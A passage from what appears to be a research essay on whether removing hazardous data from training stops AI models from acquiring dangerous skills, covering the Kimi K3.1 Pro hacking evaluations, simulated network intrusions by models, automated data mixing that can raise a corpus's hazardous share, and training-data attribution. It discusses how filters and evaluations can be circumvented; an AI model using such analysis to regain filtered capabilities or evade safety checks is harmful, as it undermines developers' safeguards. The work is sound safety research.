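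It doesn't follow that a model could derive a laboratory method, because mathematical facts are systematic, a model can check its own steps, and the models had all of the surrounding mathematics in their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested discovery in two empirical sciences. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models from two open families made discoveries, and they made more when their training data contained more facts that appear exactly once (monofacts).

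The theory behind this starts from a statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the statements in a sample are monofacts, the next true statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being absent from the sample. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this rate μ. They assume that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, and that a share ρ of the model's new statements are wild guesses instead. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the chance that it states a discovery is between α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ, ignoring small error terms. With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, that is between 1% and 10%.

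This is awkward for a developer who wants to keep as much harmless science as possible, because rare facts in the retain domain may help a model guess the missing ones. But the theory also supports the defenders' reply. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. If a method has ten missing details and the model has an even chance of guessing each, it will get all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Someone who can test only the finished method will therefore need about a thousand attempts on average, while someone who can test each detail separately will need about twenty guesses in total.

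So missing practical details hinder a capable reasoner mainly where testing is slow or uninformative. An attempted exploit works or fails within seconds, and the error message often suggests what to change. A failed biology experiment can take days without showing which step went wrong. Premise 3 is therefore less believable for hacking than for biological weapons, though better simulations of biology would weaken it there too.

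A model can also appear to rediscover a theory when it is recalling it from training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted earlier findings. The test used three episodes from the history of science and two that the researchers constructed. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the original names and 48% when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100% either way, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols. Accuracy on the constructed episodes also fell, from 83% to 25%, so the names must have helped in some way other than prompting recall of history.

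### Models from before 1931

A model trained only on old text can't have read about later discoveries, so it can't produce them from memory. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation.

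Researchers have so far tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. With a few example programs in the prompt and 100 tries per problem, the models solved some exercises in Python. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small edits to the examples. The models improved slowly with scale and stayed far behind models of the same design trained on the modern web.

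We can't infer much about a filtered frontier model from this weak result. The 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and its training cutoff removed nearly a century of science along with the subject of the test. Filtering one topic out of a modern model's training data would still leave in the material related to that topic.

Keeping later knowledge out was also difficult. The 13-billion-parameter model knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a classifier meant to remove such text. Old books can contain modern introductions, and AI systems used to transcribe scans sometimes inserted modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and treats correct answers about later events as a warning. This works well for arbitrary facts, such as a president's name, but badly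 for scientific ideas, because a model might work out the right answer without having seen it in leaked text.

### Skills learned by practice

Reinforcement learning challenges premise 3 more directly, because the reward check only has to establish that an attempt worked, not how it worked. A model rewarded for opening simulated locks could learn a trick that no document describes, so a search of the whole corpus would not reveal it.

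Practice can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a million attempts will produce about 100 successes. If one in a billion succeeds, a million attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing any. Filtering can therefore help by making a first success very unlikely. But developers routinely make it more likely by rewarding partial progress or starting with easier tasks.

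Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives a model its capabilities and that post-training "simply elicits" them in a usable form. If so, practice during post-training could not draw out a skill that the model had not acquired in pretraining. But a model trained on filtered data may still have all the components of a skill and just not combine them. It makes no difference to a safety case whether practice then creates the skill or elicits it, because the finished model can do something that its documents never taught.

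*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, an early experiment, is a model first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test, and a later version did better. But someone who knew how physics turned out had picked the observations, and knowing which anomaly matters is a large part of a discovery. An attacker who doesn't know the missing method can't give a model that kind of help.

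Attackers may not need to set up this practice themselves, because developers set up similar practice for ordinary commercial reasons. Software tasks are popular for reinforcement learning since a computer can check the results. Removing hacking data, as the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro did, achieves less if the model then spends its post-training finding and fixing faults in programs. To judge Premise 3, a reviewer would need to know which tasks the model practised and what earned a reward, as well as which documents it was trained on.

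### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train two frontier-scale models on the same corpus, except that one model's copy would omit every document on two harmless subjects. A computer should be able to check success in one subject, such as an obscure family of data-compression methods. The other should require laboratory work, such as growing a crystal that is difficult to produce. Using harmless subjects instead of dangerous ones would let the researchers publish everything.

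Before filtering, they would plant a few invented details in the documents due for removal, such as a false name for a method's inventor. These details are arbitrary, so a filtered model that can reproduce them must have been trained on a document that the filter missed. If a model produces the method but can't reproduce any of the details, it probably derived the method. This would separate leaks from discoveries, which can't be done reliably with the models trained on old text.

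The researchers would then ask both models to recall facts about each subject, solve problems by combining permitted facts, and devise a working method from scratch. They would rename things to make them harder to recognise. The models would have no search tools, because premise 5 covers looking up the answer. Each model would take the tests before post-training, after ordinary post-training, and after extra practice on neighbouring tasks. At each stage the researchers would increase the number of attempts until the filtered model matched the unfiltered one or the budget ran out, and report the cost of the attempts.

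Premise 3 would fail for skills that a computer can check if the filtered model caught up on data compression with little effort. If the model explained the principles of crystal growth but could not produce a crystal after many laboratory attempts, the defenders would be right about practical detail. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether larger models depend less on the missing documents, as in the translation experiments, or more, as in the medical ones.

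Training two frontier models for one experiment would be very expensive. Any developer that already filters hazardous content could run a cheaper version by also withholding a harmless subject from the same training run, planting the invented details, and testing the finished model on that subject. The comparison would be rougher without a second model trained on unfiltered data, but the developer would learn whether a model of that size can work out what its filter removed.

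## Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open model with hacking data removed

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has published the closest thing to such a comparison for a model near the frontier. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and gave hacking scores for two versions of the model, one trained with security material and one without. It released the weights of the second version in November. The comparison is much rougher than the experiment described above, mainly because Moonshot appears to have filtered out security material only in the later stages of training.

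### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company released in July. The main change was much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the post says about hacking. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security content in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this somewhat understates the developers' role, since someone included the security tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

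There is no public evidence that Moonshot ever filtered K3's pretraining data for hacking. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from "the training corpus" and the reinforcement learning environments, which can give the impression that the filter covered pretraining. But Moonshot had finished pretraining K3 months earlier, and according to NVIDIA's page on K3, the model card doesn't disclose the pretraining datasets. K3 also found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report on the model. This ability suggests that Moonshot did not filter the pretraining data for hacking, or that the filter had little effect.

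It is also unclear whether Moonshot repeated K3's mid-training without the security content or kept that training and added a new, filtered round. If it added a new round, K3.1 Pro started with everything K3 had already learned about hacking.

### Perhaps two tasks out of 21

Moonshot's internal test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. According to Maier, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences switched on, meaning it had to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. It had three attempts at each task.

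The version trained with security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the earlier K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

The four scores match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the model trained without the security data solved two fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Rerunning the same two models might even reverse their order.

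The success rate fell by about a tenth, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. The number of attempts an attacker needs may be a better measure of the effect than either. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would need a little over four attempts, about 40% more, to match what the other version would achieve in three. This is only a rough estimate, because real tasks differ in difficulty and extra attempts may never solve the hardest ones. But the obstacle is very small compared with what supporters of filtering hope for.

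### Where the remaining ability came from

The case mainly tests premise 4, that no later training stage supplies the capability. Moonshot's own account is good evidence that later stages can supply it, and they seem to have supplied a surprising amount after the security material was removed. The filtered version gained 47.7 points over K3, about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point gain.

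Three explanations fit this result, and they count against different premises. The filter may have missed much of the security material, which would make premise 2 false. Moonshot could test this by measuring the filter's recall on a labelled sample of the mid-training data. General coding practice may also have taught the model to exploit flaws, since debugging and hacking overlap so much, which would make premise 3 false for hacking. Or K3 may already have learned the relevant facts in pretraining but lacked the persistence to use them.

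K3's failures make the last explanation plausible. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 failed to produce a working exploit for 75% of the tasks that required gaining higher privileges in an operating system's kernel. According to arxiviq's summary of the report, K3 often had the parts of an attack but didn't finish putting them together. It also chose poor strategies against the system's defences, got stuck in unproductive debugging and submitted answers without checking them properly. Much of this is a lack of general competence at long tasks, which more practice at ordinary programming would improve. A filter for security content wouldn't remove that practice from the training data.

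Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, because both versions presumably share the same pretraining. It also doesn't show how a model would perform if its developer had removed security material from every stage of training. Researchers in the protein and biology experiments trained their filtered models from scratch for this reason. The 9.5 points therefore shouldn't be cited as the most that filtering can achieve against hacking, or as evidence that the model lacks knowledge of hacking.

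The test is also relevant to premise 5. The model received the flawed program's source code and a hint, so it didn't need to remember anything about that particular flaw. Real attackers can often give a model source code too, because the code of much important software is public. They don't need to find a hazardous dataset, which was the main remaining obstacle in the biological case.

### Kimi K3 and the alleged distillation

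Outside tests of the earlier K3 had made it look much less dangerous. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed K3 within a week of its release. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32% and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws, while the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20.

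K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure what the models could do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

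Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models, but in vulnerability research it did not develop promising work into a proven result.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a conjecture about why K3 was so good at general programming but so weak at exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable into K3. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about attacking computers. If the allegation is true, the classifiers would have accidentally filtered the answers K3 learned from, leaving a lot of programming and very little hacking.

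The idea is ingenious, but there is little evidence for it. The distillation is only alleged, and the joint assessment doesn't mention it. Moonshot says it used distillation to build K3, but from specialised teacher models it had trained itself. The Decoder argues that the test results support the conjecture because the American models showed their full hacking ability only with their safeguards off. That explains why the ability would have been hard to copy through a public service, but it doesn't show that Moonshot copied anything. GLM-5.2, an open model from another Chinese developer, also failed to achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, and Irregular saw it stop short in vulnerability research in the same way. K3 may simply have had the usual weaknesses of open models at that time.

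Even if the conjecture is right, the protection from the accidental filter didn't last long. About three months after K3's release, more reinforcement learning, with the security tasks removed, had raised the score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 81.0%. A reviewer who concluded in July that K3's weak results showed a lasting inability would have been wrong by October.

### A claim about the frontier

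Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it also said that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not claim that K3.1 Pro can't hack, and the 81% score it published would make such a claim hard to defend.

Moonshot's claim is about marginal risk, like the one Reflection made for Beam. Unlike an inability argument, which concerns what the model itself can do, it depends on what other companies' models can do. It could be true of a very dangerous model if a more dangerous one were already available. As long as the most capable models keep improving, it would also allow each new open model to be more capable than the last, with no level at which releases would have to stop.

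The claim also leaves out the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights. An open model can therefore expand what criminals can freely use even if it isn't the most capable model in the world.

Moonshot argues in reply that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. This is a real benefit, and filtering reduces it because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. Baptista reports that a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that help find software flaws.

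On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered version scored above DeepSeek's open model and the released, filtered version scored below it. But if the test had 21 tasks, each gap is a single task.

### Three simulated networks

AISI published the first detailed outside result on 8 December 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compared the model with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. AISI found that the two performed comparably, and it calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of completed attacks.

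| Network | Deliberate way in | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Yes | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Yes | 1 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | No | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life imitates a small company's network with antivirus software on every machine. The attacker starts inside and has to complete 23 steps. On average, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In the advanced version, the attacker starts outside with no password and can reach only one vulnerable website. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21, and the two models performed similarly on average. Zero Energy has no known weakness. Neither model broke in, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every run they completed.

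A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, one complete attack would cost about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second. These are modest sums for a criminal, although the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody defended the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. There were also too few attempts to detect a modest difference between the two models.

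K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it, so any protection had to come from the missing data. Removing the hacking data did not stop the model from attacking a small company's network on its own, which is enough to defeat a general argument that it can't hack. The twelve failed attempts on Zero Energy are consistent with a narrower argument, that the model can't break into a well-secured network with no known flaws. But twelve failures by an unmodified model are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

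The test results are consistent with Moonshot's actual claim. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model about four and a half months older, and OpenAI's newer models were clearly better. In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. It cautioned then that this estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same large jumps that closed models had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro reached that higher level roughly within the estimated lag, even though security data had been removed from its training data.

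AISI's result is consistent with the 9.5-point drop because the two tests measured different skills. AISI did not test exploit development, and it compared the released model with Mythos 5, not with Moonshot's unfiltered version. It also ran K3.1 Pro through an online service, so it did not directly settle whether the downloadable weights would be as good, which replies to O'Brien had questioned.

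Maier suggests asking other developers to publish scores with and without filtering, as Moonshot did. The scores would be more useful if the developer gave both versions of the model to an outside institute. The institute could run both on the same simulated networks, with enough attempts to detect a modest difference, and find out whether removing the security data made attacks any harder to carry out.

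## Whether automated data mixing brings hazardous content back

Moonshot's filter determined which material K3.1 Pro could train on in its later stages. A developer also has to decide how much of each permitted source to use, and increasingly an algorithm or an AI agent makes that decision. If the algorithm or agent gives more weight to the sources where the filter misses the most, the model trains on more hazardous text, even though the filter and the list of sources are the same.

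### Why proportions matter

A model may fail to learn a fact that is in its training data if the fact is too rare. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text, then tested whether the models remembered details such as birth dates and employers. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped, and a smaller model trained with biographies at 20% saw each one about 3,000 times but still recalled almost none of the details.

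Gu and colleagues explain that a model has limited capacity, which training fills with whatever most reduces the model's errors. Larger models have room for rarer facts, so the threshold falls as models grow. These percentages are far higher than any hazardous share in a real corpus because the models were tiny and had many biographies to learn (320,000 for the smaller model and 1.28 million for the larger). How often each fact appears matters more than the total, and the models remembered more when the researchers used fewer biographies and repeated each one more often.

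Image generators are a looser analogy. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one on 7.94 million images, of which 96,000 were unsafe (violent or sexual, for instance), and 20.6% of its outputs were unsafe, mostly in response to prompts designed to provoke them. When they included the same 96,000 images in a training set of one million, 26.2% of outputs were unsafe. Producing unsafe imagery is closer to a tendency than to technical knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about weapons. But both experiments suggest that a count of the hazardous documents in a corpus is hard to interpret without the mixture weights.

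### How the main methods choose a mixture

A mixture gives each source a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Testing many mixtures on a full-sized model would take far too much compute, so most methods train small proxy models and use the results to choose weights for the large one.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method of automated data mixing. The method first trains a small reference model on default weights, then trains a second small model while an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights. The algorithm shifts weight towards sources where the second model's loss most exceeds the reference model's, a gap called excess loss. Training adjusts the second model's parameters θ to minimise the sum Σ αᵢ(Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference)), where Lᵢ is the loss on source i, while the algorithm adjusts the weights α to maximise it. The weights, averaged over the run,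 become the mixture for the large model. A mixture found using models of 280 million parameters raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points.

Two methods from 2024 predict results instead. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that a simple formula predicts the loss on source i from the proportions r of all the sources:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the loss that changing the mixture can't remove, kᵢ sets the scale, and tᵢⱼ is negative if training on source j helps with source i. The researchers fit these numbers to small training runs and choose the proportions with the lowest predicted loss on a validation set (text kept out of training). A one-billion-parameter model trained on their mixture matched one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

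In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a general regression model to predict a model's performance from its data mixture. They trained 512 models of one million parameters each on random mixtures, fitted the regression to the results, and averaged the 100 mixtures predicted to perform best. In the main experiment, they aimed to minimize loss on general web text. The method assumes rank invariance, meaning that the best mixture for small models is also the best for large ones.

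All three start with sources that people have already separated, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead found the groups automatically. It sorted documents by meaning into 1,000 clusters, discarded the poor ones and merged the rest, which made 21 groups together with some existing datasets. It then tested 64 mixtures on proxy models, followed by 32 new ones that a predictor picked as promising and 16 more picked the same way. CLIMB optimises the mixture for whatever validation tasks the researchers choose, so it can optimise directly for a science exam.

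### Mixing in 2026

Current methods mostly refine this scheme. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The method minimises the average loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. *Olmix* also reuses old weights when developers add or revise a dataset, so they don't have to repeat the whole search.

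Poolside, which makes coding models, describes a similar system in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). For each search, Poolside trained about 60 proxy models on mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. It fitted a predictor fⱼ for each of five abilities, including coding, mathematics and scientific knowledge, and chose the mixture x that maximised Σ wⱼfⱼ(x), where wⱼ is the weight given to ability j. AI agents at Poolside also design and run experiments that test individual training choices.

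The weights may also change while the model trains. *RegMix-D* (2026) uses the current mixture and training step to predict how the loss will change. It can set a complete schedule of weights before training or adjust them during the run. In the second case, nobody can review the final proportions before training.

AI agents can also replace the fixed search procedure. In *AutoData*, from the company Weco AI and unrelated to the question-writing system of nearly the same name, an agent writes a program that selects documents, trains a small model on the selection, and uses the model's score to revise the program. The programs can use a document's length, repetitiveness, topic, format and predictability, and sometimes another model's count of the document's factual and reasoning errors. None of these features measures hazard. The best program for general tests raised a 1.3-billion-parameter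 model's score slightly, from 0.261 with random selection to 0.273.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents choose the data sources as well as their proportions. They search Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, for post-training data, download what looks useful, fine-tune a model on it, and change their selection principles after seeing the model's scores. A person who approved an initial list of sources has therefore not approved the resulting corpus.

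### The suspected pull towards hazardous sources

If the objective is a score in biology, chemistry or coding, an optimiser should give more weight to the sources that improve that score. Those sources may also be the closest to hazardous content. The hazardous share of the training data is h = Σ wᵢfᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of source i and fᵢ is the fraction of that source that is hazardous.

Suppose that after filtering, one token in a million is hazardous in general web text and one in 10,000 in science text. A model trains on 10 trillion tokens from these two sources.

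| Weight of science text | Hazardous tokens from web text | Hazardous tokens from science text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 million | 100 million | 109 million |
| 20% | 8 million | 200 million | 208 million |
| 30% | 7 million | 300 million | 307 million |

Raising science from 10% to 30% nearly triples the number of hazardous tokens, with no change to the filter. To get back to 109 million, the developer would have to remove about two-thirds of the hazardous text left in the science source. If the filter had 99% recall on that source, it would now need about 99.7%.

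Changing the mix may not add any new documents to the corpus. If the developer has only one trillion tokens of science text, giving it a 30% weight in a 10-trillion-token training run means going through it three times. A search of the stored corpus would find the same hazardous passages as before, and a reviewer would need the mixing weights to see that the model had trained on each of them three times.

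Some published mixtures are consistent with this suspicion. When Diao and colleagues optimised for the science part of the MMLU exam, CLIMB gave 61% of the weight to a cluster about biology, genetics, astronomy and climate, and 36% to one about physics and materials. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its optimised web mixture "dramatically upweights STEM domains", including software development. Poolside's optimised mixture raised the score on one coding test by a relative 43% and slightly lowered several commonsense scores. Code datasets contributed strongly to coding ability.

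Other objectives have the opposite effect. DoReMi is not optimized for any particular task. On a standard public corpus, it cut the two sources of biomedical papers from 19% of the mixture to under 2% and GitHub from 4.3% to 1.8%, while raising general web text from 11% to 61%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that general web text, not Wikipedia, had the strongest positive correlation with performance across their tests. Even the automated mixing in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which optimizes for reasoning and tool use, produced a mixture with 59.2% generic web text.

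Biology is also a broad subject, so the optimiser may have moved towards biology overall while moving away from dangerous biology. CLIMB had a separate cluster about diagnosing, preventing and controlling diseases, which seems closer to pathogen research than astronomy does. When the target was the science exam, that cluster and 18 others shared the remaining 3% of the weight. The cluster labels are too rough to show whether this happened, since GPT-4o wrote them after reading 100 documents from each cluster.

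No published study appears to have measured the hazardous share of a corpus before and after optimising its mixture, so the claim that optimisation raises that share is an inference. The arithmetic is certain and the shift towards science is well documented for some objectives, but the hazardous fractions in the example are invented. A developer with a classifier and both sets of mixture weights could measure the change without training another model, although the measurement would miss any hazardous content the classifier can't recognise.

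### Capping the hazardous share

The simplest remedy is to constrain the optimiser to keep h below a chosen limit. In the example, a limit of 200 million hazardous tokens would hold science text to about 19% of the mixture. The constraint is easy to add because h is a weighted sum and *Olmix* already handles a constraint of the same kind, which limits how often training may repeat any source.

The *Olmix* experiments also indicate that the limit on repetition should apply to the final optimisation. When the researchers allowed at most four repetitions in the small proxy runs but left the final optimisation unrestricted, the chosen mixture repeated one source five times. Restricting the final optimisation kept the mixture within the limit, and restricting it alone gave better models than restricting both stages, probably because the proxy runs then covered more of the possible mixtures. A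 developer who kept hazardous sources scarce only in the proxy runs could likewise end up with a final mixture that used more of them.

A penalty is more flexible than a cap. It subtracts an amount proportional to h from a mixture's score, so the optimiser adds more hazardous text only if performance improves enough. *Olmix* penalises moving away from the natural sizes of the sources, and a moderate penalty improved the final model because it kept the optimiser from choosing mixtures based on small errors in its predictions. A cap is better for a safety case because it sets a maximum, whereas a large enough gain on a coding test can always outweigh the penalty for more hazardous text.

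Both remedies need an estimate of each source's hazardous fraction. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes report cards that list how often harmful content appears per million tokens in each part of a mixture. It counts harmful phrases, which works better for abuse than for a laboratory method written in ordinary scientific language. The classifier used for filtering can't reliably measure what remains, because it would flag almost nothing in text it has already filtered. A better estimate multiplies the share flagged before filtering by the filter's independently measured miss rate. If 1% of the science text was hazardous and the filter missed 1% of that, one token in 10,000 would still be hazardous.

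A topic's hazardous fraction can also change after it is estimated. Olmo 3's developers repeated the higher-quality pages within each topic, up to seven times. If hazardous pages score well for quality, this repetition raises the topic's hazardous fraction even when the topic's total weight stays the same. The cap therefore has to use each document's weight in the final training data.

### Fixed limits on sources

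A developer can instead limit how much text comes from each source, for example by allowing at most 20% science text, which avoids having to estimate hazard. An outsider could check this limit from the training logs. A 20% limit would allow 208 million hazardous tokens in the example, almost twice the original number, but not 307 million.

Poolside set a related limit on its trial mixtures. It drew them from around a mixture that people had designed, and rejected any that differed too much from it, to avoid unrealistic mixtures. The difference is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, so moving ten percentage points from web text to science counts as 0.2. Applying the same rule to the final mixture would limit how much weight could shift to hazardous sources, including ones nobody had identified as hazardous.

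Some programs written by agents have such limits built in. *AutoData*'s best program for predicting text fills a third of the corpus with random documents. For the rest, it repeatedly draws three documents and keeps one. Even if one type of document were kept whenever it was drawn, it would appear at most about 2.3 times as often as in the original pool (one-third plus two-thirds of three). For the best program for general tests, the maximum is 1.5 times. The agent presumably chose this structure because variety improved the scores, but a reviewer can work out the limit from the code. The limit would no longer hold if the agent rewrote the program or, as in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, fetched new data. A limit on agents' data sources would have to exclude every unassessed source.

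Fixed limits weaken abilities that customers want. As *Olmix* loosened its repetition limit, the share of software development in the mixture kept rising and the share of literature fell. A strict limit on code would remove much of the optimiser's gain, and would probably do little to reduce the model's hacking ability, which it can learn from ordinary programming.

### Hazard tests in the small runs

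Developers could also give each proxy model a hazard test and prefer the mixtures whose models score low. In Poolside's formula, this would mean adding a dangerous subject with a negative weight. The WMDP quiz is a natural choice because Li and colleagues designed it as an automatic measure for repeated use. But an optimiser might lower the score by removing harmless biology or text that looks like a quiz. A test of harmless biology would help to detect the first problem, and a hazard test in another format would help to detect the second.

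A more basic difficulty is that small models know very little. If every proxy model guesses at random on the quiz, the scores can't be used to tell a safe mixture from a dangerous one. *Olmix* avoids part of this problem for ordinary tasks by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise before the model starts choosing that answer. A hazard test could do the same, but this would not always be enough, because Gu and colleagues found that the sudden jump in knowledge appears in this kind of continuous measure too.

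### Whether small runs can predict a large model

Small runs are often good at ranking mixtures by average performance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, predictions from one-million-parameter models had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of models 1,000 times larger. *Olmix* found a weaker correlation of 0.73 for one-million-parameter models, and about 0.9 for models with 30 million parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports correlations below 0.75 with standard learning rates (the size of each training update), and higher correlations with much smaller rates. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small runs become inaccurate for harder targets such as mathematics and code, which are the most relevant to hacking.

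A correct ranking of averages doesn't show whether a large model will have one particular ability. Suppose the share of training data that a model needs in order to learn a subject halves whenever the model triples in size, and that a model with 100 million parameters needs 8%. Then a model with 2.7 billion parameters needs 1%, and one with 8.1 billion needs 0.5%. If the subject makes up 0.7% of a developer's mixture, test models with up to 2.7 billion parameters would show no sign of having learned it, but the 8.1-billion-parameter model would learn it. The opposite error is also possible, because filtering has often had a greater effect on larger models.

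Small runs could still be useful if researchers looked for the threshold instead of waiting for the ability to appear. They could take a harmless subject of similar difficulty, raise its share of the training data until models of several sizes learned it, and extrapolate the threshold to the size of the planned model. This approach is reasonable for factual knowledge, because Gu and colleagues found that the threshold follows a power law in model size, both for invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia. They also saw a sudden jump in models' ability to calculate the slope of a line, a simple mathematical task. Nobody has shown that the approach works for a skill that a model assembles from many permitted documents.

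*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small experiments can't by themselves establish that their results will hold at a larger scale. That requires checking with larger models. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) did this for ordinary benchmarks by including model size in its formula and testing the chosen mixtures on models of up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion were active at a time. A comparable check for hazardous abilities would require training increasingly large models on the same mixture and giving each the same hazard tests.

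For a frontier model, the last step in that series is the training run itself. The developer could test saved copies of the model during the run and reduce the weight of science text if the hazard scores began to rise. This is technically feasible, since methods such as *RegMix-D* already change the mixture during training, but by the time the scores rose, the model would have trained on some of the hazardous text.

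## Whether training-data attribution can trace dangerous knowledge to its source

When a saved copy of a model starts to do well on a hazard test, the developer learns that something in the training data taught it the subject, but not which documents did. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a model's output or ability. A developer could use them to find material that a filter missed or, more ambitiously, to try to show that a dangerous ability has no source in the corpus.

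Attribution can find a missed document just by ranking it near the top of a list that a person then reads. Showing that there is no source is much harder, because the method has to be right about every document it ranked low or never ranked.

### Retraining without a document

The ideal test is to delete the forum thread about the safe, retrain the model from scratch, and ask the new model how to open the safe. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard but explains that nobody can carry it out in full, because it would take one training run for every document, and a large corpus has billions.

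Even with unlimited computing power, randomness in training would complicate measuring the effect of one document. The starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and that difference can easily be larger than the document's effect. To address this, researchers can average over many runs or hold the randomness fixed.

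Duplicated knowledge is harder to trace. If ten forum threads describe the same trick, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, since the model still learns the trick from the other nine. The test would give all ten threads a score near zero, although deleting them together would remove the ability. Testing every possible group of documents would reveal this, but even 300 documents form about 2 × 10^90 groups, far too many to test.

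### The influence-function estimate

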